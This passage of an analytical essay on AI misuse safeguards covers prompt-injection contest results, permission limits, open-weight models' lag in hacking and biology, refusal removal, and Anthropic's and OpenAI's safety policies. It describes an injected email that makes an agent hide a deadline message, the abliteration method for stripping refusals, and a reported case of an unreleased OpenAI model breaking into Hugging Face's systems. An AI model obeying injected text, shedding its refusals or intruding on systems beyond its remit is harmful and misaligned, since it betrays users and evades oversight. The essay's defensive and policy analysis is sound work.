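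The largest public measurement comes from a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

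Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies, much like a universal jailbreak.

Contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually don't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks of this kind. But the rates include every experiment a contestant made. Of the 67,634 attacks that contestants thought worth submitting for judgment, about 13% succeeded. A real attacker can also experiment on a private copy of the agent and send out only what works.

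Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The newest models resist attacks much better than those of a year ago. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers allowed 15 tries on a Gray Swan test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser test, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 without extra protection. With two added safeguards, one that scans incoming text and one that stops dangerous actions, they failed in all 129 scenarios.

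That is an impressive result, but no successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Results also vary widely with the kind of agent and the number of tries. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface in February, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th try, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rate without safeguards rose slowly for so many tries, so the model must have resisted some scenarios far better than others.

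In OpenAI's latest results, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If that means each indirect attack has an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker needs only 24 tries for an even chance of at least one success. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

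A safeguard against one kind of misuse can affect protection against another. When a classifier stops Fable 5.1 from answering, some products pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than either Opus 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic includes these handovers in its prompt injection tests, and any developer that passes blocked requests to another model should do the same.

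### What limiting permissions achieves

The damage from a hijacking depends on what the agent has access to. Suppose a malicious newsletter reaches a million inboxes that the same agent reads, and hijacks the agent in 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If the agent can only write summaries, 5,000 people get a misleading summary. If it can also send email and make payments, the attacker may be able to empty 5,000 accounts, even though the model has no knowledge of weapons and has never refused or granted a dangerous request.

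Security engineers respond with least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its current task requires. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests one version. Before the agent reads anything from outside, software works out from the user's request which tools the task should need and blocks all the others. This prevented about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that was blocked.

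The test replayed recorded attacks on an older agent that attackers could hijack 45.7% of the time. The defence may help current models less, because a newer agent followed none of 20 injections even without it. But 20 attacks are too few to show that the newer agent doesn't need a defence.

Developers can also divide an assistant's work between agents. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that 649 of 22,899 attacks worked on an email assistant. The researchers then split the assistant into one agent that reads messages but can't send any and another that can send them but doesn't read the originals. Only 2 of the 649 attacks still worked, and none did once the second agent received just a few labelled fields, such as sender, subject and summary. The surrounding software enforces the split, so the first agent can't send an email whatever a message says. But these attacks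 were written for the undivided assistant, and an attacker who knew about the split would try to get false information into the summary.

Limiting an agent's tools does not prevent harm it can do with the tools it needs. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, which was all the attacker wanted in the contest's deadline scenario. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also describes malicious tools that corrupt the results of other tools, and concludes that no single control is enough.

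A low hijacking rate can also hide excessive access. *Ajar* (2026) points out that if an agent happens to ignore an injection, the test records a success even when the defence would have let the harmful action through, and the next injection may work. *Ajar* therefore also tests the defence on actions the agent never attempted, and counts how many unnecessary ones it would allow.

An agent that reads only public pages and can't act on anyone's accounts usually needs only average-case resistance to prompt injection. One that reads messages from strangers and can move money, publish code or send private files has to withstand the best injection a skilled outsider can write. No model does so reliably yet, so the developer should also have separate software show the user each payment or transfer and wait for approval. The user can't rely on the agent's description of its next action alone, because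 every winning attack in the contest had to keep the user from noticing.

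## Subtracting what freely downloadable models already offer

Someone who wants to hijack an agent has to attack whichever model the victim uses, but someone who wants help with an exploit or a pathogen can choose the model and will sensibly pick one that doesn't refuse. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates because anyone can download them and run them in private, though a closed model with weak safeguards may also work.

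The formula for expected harm counts only the help a model gives beyond the attacker's best alternative. If an open model gives nearly the same help as a closed one, even a perfect safeguard on the closed model prevents little harm, while its false positives hinder honest users just as much.

### The marginal-risk argument

Researchers first worked out this subtraction to judge open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the thing to measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what existing technology already makes possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

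1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that people who disagreed about open models had often studied different steps in assessing the risk and made different assumptions. They judged the research at the time insufficient to establish the marginal risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. The research on cyberattacks is no longer insufficient, because government institutes now regularly test models' ability to carry them out.

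A closed developer can reverse these steps and ask how much risk would remain if its own model refused everything. But the argument becomes circular if open and closed developers both rely on it. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, it partly justified the release by noting that closed models already public for at least three months were better at hacking (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

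Those closed models are protected by classifiers, but anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can run it without them. An attacker who must beat a classifier to reach a skill is in a much worse position than one who has it on a private machine. If the closed developers then relaxed their classifiers because K3.1 Pro had caught up, each side would have used the other's release as its reason, and nobody would have decided whether the skill should be freely available. The baseline therefore has to be the help an attacker can get with safeguards in place.

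### How far open models trail in general

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

This lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, so nearly a third of the 93-day lag has built up since then. Over a longer period, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January on a different index. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

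The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth.

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai ranked its open model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

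### The lag in hacking

A developer deciding about cyber safeguards needs to know how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones in hacking, which can be more or less than their general lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December overall but one from February at hacking, so its lag was about six months overall and four months in hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the same model is four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. In 2025, open models trailed by six to ten months.

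By October the order had reversed, and open models were further behind on hacking than on general capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trailed closed models by six to seven months. Their colleagues at Epoch AI had measured a general lag of four months in May. One likely reason for the longer lag on hacking is that closed models had jumped ahead there in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that its July result didn't predict how soon open models would repeat that jump.

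The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even as the lag between them shrinks, if capabilities are improving faster. AISI earlier estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months in late 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026. At the slower pace, an eight-month lag leaves closed models twice as capable as open ones. At the faster pace, the shorter lag of five and a half months leaves them 2^(5.5/4.7), or about 2.25, times as capable.

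An average score can also hide whether a model can complete the step that matters. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But the test awards points for partial progress, such as crashing the browser's code engine. Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code, the step that lets an attacker take over a machine, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 of them on average. On that evidence, a safeguard against writing browser exploits still protected a capability that no downloadable model offered.

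The same model did better against the simulated corporate network described earlier. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and all 32 in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models completed all 32 in six or seven attempts out of ten. That difference may matter little to an attacker who can run an open model ten times, at least on a network that nobody is monitoring.

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards because it thought the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete exploits without human help, which Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. They bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of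 the time with simple techniques.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits when open models look dangerous. But independent testers at Irregular also found the model capable. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

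### The missing baseline in biology

The evidence for biology is much weaker. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. A confident wrong answer would have counted the same as a correct one, so the result measures willingness to help and is weak evidence about uplift.

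General science scores suggest a small gap, but the tests don't cover what a trained person stuck on a dangerous experiment would ask. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% right and Mythos Preview got 92.9%. Scores that high don't separate the models well, and the gap was wider on harder olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83%. AISI cautions that its cyber results don't carry over to other skills, so a developer can't use the lag in hacking to estimate the lag here either.

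The developer can fix this by adding to its uplift trials a group that uses the best open model with its refusals removed. Comparing that group with people using the new model would measure the part of the uplift that a safeguard can affect.

### Why refusals don't survive on open weights

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less data than teaching the model the subject would, because the training only has to change whether the model answers.

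Another method, abliteration, stops most refusals without new training. The user records the model's internal activations (the lists of numbers it computes while reading a prompt) for some requests it refuses and some it answers. The difference between the average activations for the two groups, scaled to length 1, gives a direction r associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so that each activation h becomes h − (h·r)r, which removes the part of h that points along r. The edited model keeps most of its abilities.

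Classifiers, monitoring and bans don't help once the model runs on the attacker's own computer. AISI's testers met little resistance even without retraining. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, sometimes refused a hacking task, so the testers asked again.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, once for biology and once for hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High danger level in both fields. In biology, the retrained model may have slightly exceeded other open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

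Those models are long out of date, but the method is still the right way to measure a baseline, and the 2026 government tests did not fully follow it. CAISI left the refusal training in place when it measured capabilities. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The lead held by developers of closed models may therefore be somewhat shorter than the published figures.

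An attacker also has to be able to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a novice would have to rent hardware or use someone else's service. Smaller models that run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A closed model can therefore be several months ahead of the models a well-funded team can run, and close to a year ahead of those someone working alone can run at home.

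Once attackers have the hardware, the price of an attack won't stop them. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's lower ability.

### What removing dangerous training data achieves

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which is harder than removing a refusal.

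Moonshot tried this for K3.1 Pro and, unusually, published a comparison. Maier explains that the model had become better at hacking as a side effect of more training on general coding data and some security tasks. Moonshot removed the security-related data from two late stages of training. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and up to three tries to run its own code on the target.

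Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's scores:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open rival) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by about a sixth. If every task were equally hard and tries were independent, the released model would succeed on 42% of tries and the unfiltered one on 54%, so an attacker could make up the difference with one or two more tries. But the released model may now fail some tasks however often the attacker tries, so the removal probably achieved a little more than this.

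It did very little to lower the baseline, because an attacker who wants a model for hacking can download V4.1-Flash, which scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did avoid raising the best score among open models from 85.7% to 90.5%.

Filtering was bound to be difficult here because writing exploits takes much the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) also describes the model as a further-trained Kimi K3, so it started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had.

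Filtering should work better where a harm depends on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models with other protections. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects more against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against a biologist who can give the model the relevant papers.

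### What a lead is worth

While no open model can match a closed one, robust safeguards keep the extra ability from attackers. The number of successes that a perfect safeguard averts in that time is

attempts per year × lead in years × added chance of success.

The added chance is how much more likely an attack is to succeed with the closed model than with the best open model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt some attack, the closed model would add one percentage point to each group's chance of success, and it is six months ahead of open models. A perfect safeguard would then prevent, on average, 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 successful attacks during that lead, or one for every twenty such leads.

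The value of preventing 0.05 successes depends on how much damage a success would do. The table also includes refusals that 63% of attackers eventually get past, as in the earlier example of 100 tries against a 99% refusal rate.

| Damage per success | Averted by a perfect safeguard | Averted by ordinary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (a large scam) | $2,000 | $740 |
| $1 billion (a major cyberattack) | $50 million | $18.5 million |
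| $10 trillion (a pandemic) | $500 billion | $185 billion |

No company would build a classifier to save $1,260. For the pandemic, making the safeguard robust is worth $315 billion over six months, and still more than $150 billion if the lead were only three months. Scammers make far more than ten attempts a year, but almost any open model can write their messages, so the added chance for them is close to zero.

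The calculation assumes that attackers go ahead without the better model. Some may instead wait for an open model to catch up, in which case the safeguard only delays them. If half of them wait, and defences improve enough in the meantime to stop a fifth of the successes that the delay would otherwise only postpone, the safeguard averts 0.03 successes. If all of them wait and defences don't improve, it averts none.

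Closed models' lead over open ones also matters less when an attack takes months to prepare. If the lead is six months, someone who starts preparing a biological attack today and won't need expert help for nine months can expect to get it from an open model by then. The lead matters most against attackers who can act within days, as many hackers can.

But closed models keep improving, which maintains their lead. If each half-year of progress adds another percentage point to attackers' chance of success and open models stay six months behind, that chance is always one point lower than it would be with an unguarded closed model. The safeguards then prevent 0.1 successful attacks a year for as long as the lead lasts.

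### Whether defenders can use the time

AISI, like Toner, sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic made the clearest attempt to use that time with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that the company gave defenders a head start by limiting the model to selected organisations, and that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

But in April software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model found. If they patched 500 a month (an invented figure), they could patch 3,000 of 10,000 flaws during a six-month lead. Doubling the patching rate would fix as many flaws as doubling the lead, and AI developers have more control over the rate, since they can pay people to check and fix what their models find.

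Published security fixes also help attackers who have an open model. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Classifiers on closed models can no longer prevent this, but Firefox's makers could by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

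Defences against pandemics take longer to build. Six months is not much time to get every DNA supplier to screen its orders or to expand vaccine production, even if governments start at once. In biology, the lead is valuable mostly because some attacks fail or never start while it lasts.

### When the baseline is uncertain

Robust safeguards are already pointless for some requests, such as those for scam messages and simple malicious scripts, because open models will fulfill them. The same reasoning mattered in June's dispute over Claude Fable 5, when weaker models produced the same results as the reported jailbreak.

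Before relaxing a safeguard because open models already offer the same capability, a developer should have a test showing that an open model, with its refusals removed, gives the same attacker the same help. A similar score on a general index isn't enough, as Kimi K3 showed when it failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks. The attacker's resources and skill also matter, because a model that needs a rented cluster may be no use to a novice.

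Often no such test exists, and the developer has to decide anyway. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that an open model already gives would-be pandemic attackers everything its own model could. The expected value of a perfect safeguard over six months then falls from $500 billion to $100 billion, which would still justify many false positives. For a $1 billion cyberattack, the same 80% chance cuts the value from $50 million to $10 million. That may be less than the safeguard costs legitimate users, so for cyber safeguards, a careful comparison with open models is worth paying for and repeating whenever a better open model comes out.

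## What company policies and laws require at each capability level

Most of the largest AI developers have published policies that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developers commit to stronger safeguards. A complete threshold would specify the ability that triggers it, which attackers the safeguards must stop, and how often those attackers may succeed. Companies are fairly precise about the ability and vaguer about the attackers, and they almost never give a number for the success rate.

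### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. For each one, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

| What the model can do | Whom safeguards should stop | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
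| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Maintain or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | A strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably get past the safeguards |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Well-resourced, well-staffed teams | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise governments on early detection | A strong case that even these teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights |
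| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely | The model itself | Report on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong case that the model won't do this |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Everyone, including teams backed by top-tier states and the company's own staff | Research on security, central logs of AI development, better jailbreak testing and outside review | A strong case that none of these people becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

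For known weapons, the standard depends mostly on the words "reliably" and "sustainably". A jailbreak violates it by working for months, but not by yielding one answer and then failing. A developer can meet the standard by blocking dangerous answers, detecting misuse quickly and acting on it, or both. These measures work better against novices than against people with some training, whom the threshold also covers, because trained people may need only a few answers.

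Under Anthropic's definition, a novel weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would require one of a few hundred leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because the comparison is with 2023, the later release of a capable open-weight model doesn't change whether a model crosses the threshold, although it does reduce what Anthropic's safeguards can prevent.

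Anthropic's industry recommendation for novel weapons is much stricter than the one for known weapons. It probably requires SL4, the second-highest of RAND's five levels of protection against theft. Anthropic's plan for itself tightens much less. The company promises to cover more subjects with protections at least as strong as today's, but doesn't promise that they will stop a well-resourced team. It expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will keep meeting its industry recommendation for known weapons, and it states no such expectation for novel ones.

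Automated research has the broadest set of attackers because fast AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, so that two years of progress happened in one, and automation plausibly explained much of the doubling. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 9², or 81.

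In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted on its page of policy updates that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, states that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, but doesn't identify which part.

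One part of Anthropic's plan for this level was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic hopes this approach will keep it ahead of state-sponsored attackers. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifiers would hold against a state, which could assign a large team to finding jailbreaks and keep them secret.

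None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks by users. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and put strong cyber classifiers on Fable 5, but no threshold in this policy required either step. Anthropic describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. The table is therefore an incomplete list of the abilities that need robust safeguards, since it omits one of the two fields in which Anthropic uses them most.

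### Why Anthropic stopped promising acceptable risk on its own

Anthropic used to promise more. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026 and introduced the split between company plans and industry recommendations.

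The main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while its competitors carry on, the least careful competitors set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the ability to study the strongest models. Anthropic (2026), explaining the change, gave three further difficulties:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they gave other companies and governments weak grounds for acting.
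- The US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety was slow.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND considers its top security level, meant to stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations, "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily. It rejected that option as contrary to the policy's purpose, and publishing a demanding standard that it may miss is more honest. But the new policy gives outsiders less to hold the company to, because releasing a model that a well-funded team can jailbreak would fall short of Anthropic's recommendation without breaking a promise.

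Every developer can also use the collective action argument at once, each citing the others as its reason for continuing, much as open and closed developers can cite each other's releases. Anthropic has limited its own use of the argument. If it plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then also approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

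Anthropic has also retained some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or wait until it can. Neither commitment applies in the most likely case, in which several companies have similar capabilities and at least one lacks strong safety measures.

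The policy leaves the company free to pause when no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic did so on 30 November 2026, halting the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. This is some evidence that Anthropic is still willing to pause after dropping the promise. It is weak evidence about what the company would do if a pause threatened its position, since Anthropic chose the timing of this one and can end it when it likes.

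The change matters least for safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found that it could put them in place on its own at reasonable cost, and it still plans to keep them whatever other companies do.

### How ASL-3 came into force without proof

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of safeguards for models that might help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

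Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. The company then began requiring a positive argument that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so an inconclusive result counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Opus 4 passed most of the quick biology tests, so it was hard to argue that it was safe. But passing them didn't show that it could help anyone build a weapon. Slower laboratory trials of the kind described earlier gave ambiguous results, and newer models had already overtaken the ones tested.

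This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. Unnecessary classifiers inconvenience some biologists, but the company can loosen them later, whereas nobody can undo the damage if classifiers were necessary and missing. But Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, and "we can't rule it out" persuaded fewer of them than a clear result would have.

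The most concrete robustness standard in Anthropic's current policy is also at ASL-3. The company commits to keeping classifiers "at least as robust as" its original Constitutional Classifiers, which it described in early 2025. Comparison with a specific system is easier to check than a word such as "strong". However, attackers learn, so matching the 2025 system's design isn't enough. A tester would have to use today's best attacks on both systems, and would still learn only which is more robust, not whether either is robust enough.

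### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without people |
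| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

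OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds in biology. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, like the person in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and OpenAI's Critical level resembles Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later open-weight models don't move its threshold either. However, it leaves some room to relax safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection.

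When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability level in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. For self-improvement at the same level, it requires only stronger security against theft, not protection against users. Anthropic recommends that models able to automate research withstand misuse attempts even by state-backed users. The policies differ partly because Anthropic's threshold is closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to High.

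At Critical, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't specify how small the risk must be or how confident it has to be that the safeguards achieve this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on LessWrong, mainly criticizes the safeguards section on the grounds that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. This complaint is fair, because two companies could apply the same requirement to the same classifier and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading it.

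OpenAI also sets a high threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would fall well below that threshold, so a safeguard against it wouldn't have to meet the framework's standard, though OpenAI has other rules for lesser harms.

### What the Critical level required in practice

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Astra, described earlier, was the first it treated as Critical, and so the first test of the rule to halt.

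OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in August, including some of Astra's. It kept larger runs for future versions on hold longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August, and continued smaller work under stricter controls throughout. In a single post on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never had a confirmed Critical model without adequate safeguards, so the rule never had to stop a project outright.

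OpenAI used the delay to strengthen its defences. But the company decides both when a model has reached the capability level and when the safeguards are sufficient, and it can make the two decisions together.

OpenAI also required that the safeguards "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to attack such systems from start to finish. This requirement is clear about what must be prevented but far less clear about the attacker, who could be anyone from a student to an intelligence agency.

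The published figures don't make clear what "robustly" means. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, which would catch some of those answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. But this doesn't show what share of attacks gets through all these safeguards, or what share OpenAI would have considered too high.

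The Critical standard covers the danger that a model this good at hacking could cause harm without a jailbreak or a malicious user. During a test in the summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated that model and so had not been monitoring it. New monitoring, which takes about 20% more computing power, is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

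In August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dates from December 2023, and OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage instead of by capability level. During research, OpenAI contains the model. While only staff use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. After release, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access, stops a job automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

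Arranging safeguards by stage fixes a weakness in policies that take effect mainly at release, since the Hugging Face breach happened before any release. It helps less with choosing between average-case refusal and worst-case robustness. A 35-second stop limits what a runaway model can do, but it can't retrieve an answer about a pathogen that an attacker has already obtained.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

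METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies each take their own approach but share several features, including commitments to halt development if models develop dangerous capabilities before the safeguards for them are ready. The 2025 versions of three other American frameworks show how much wording can matter, though companies often revise these documents.

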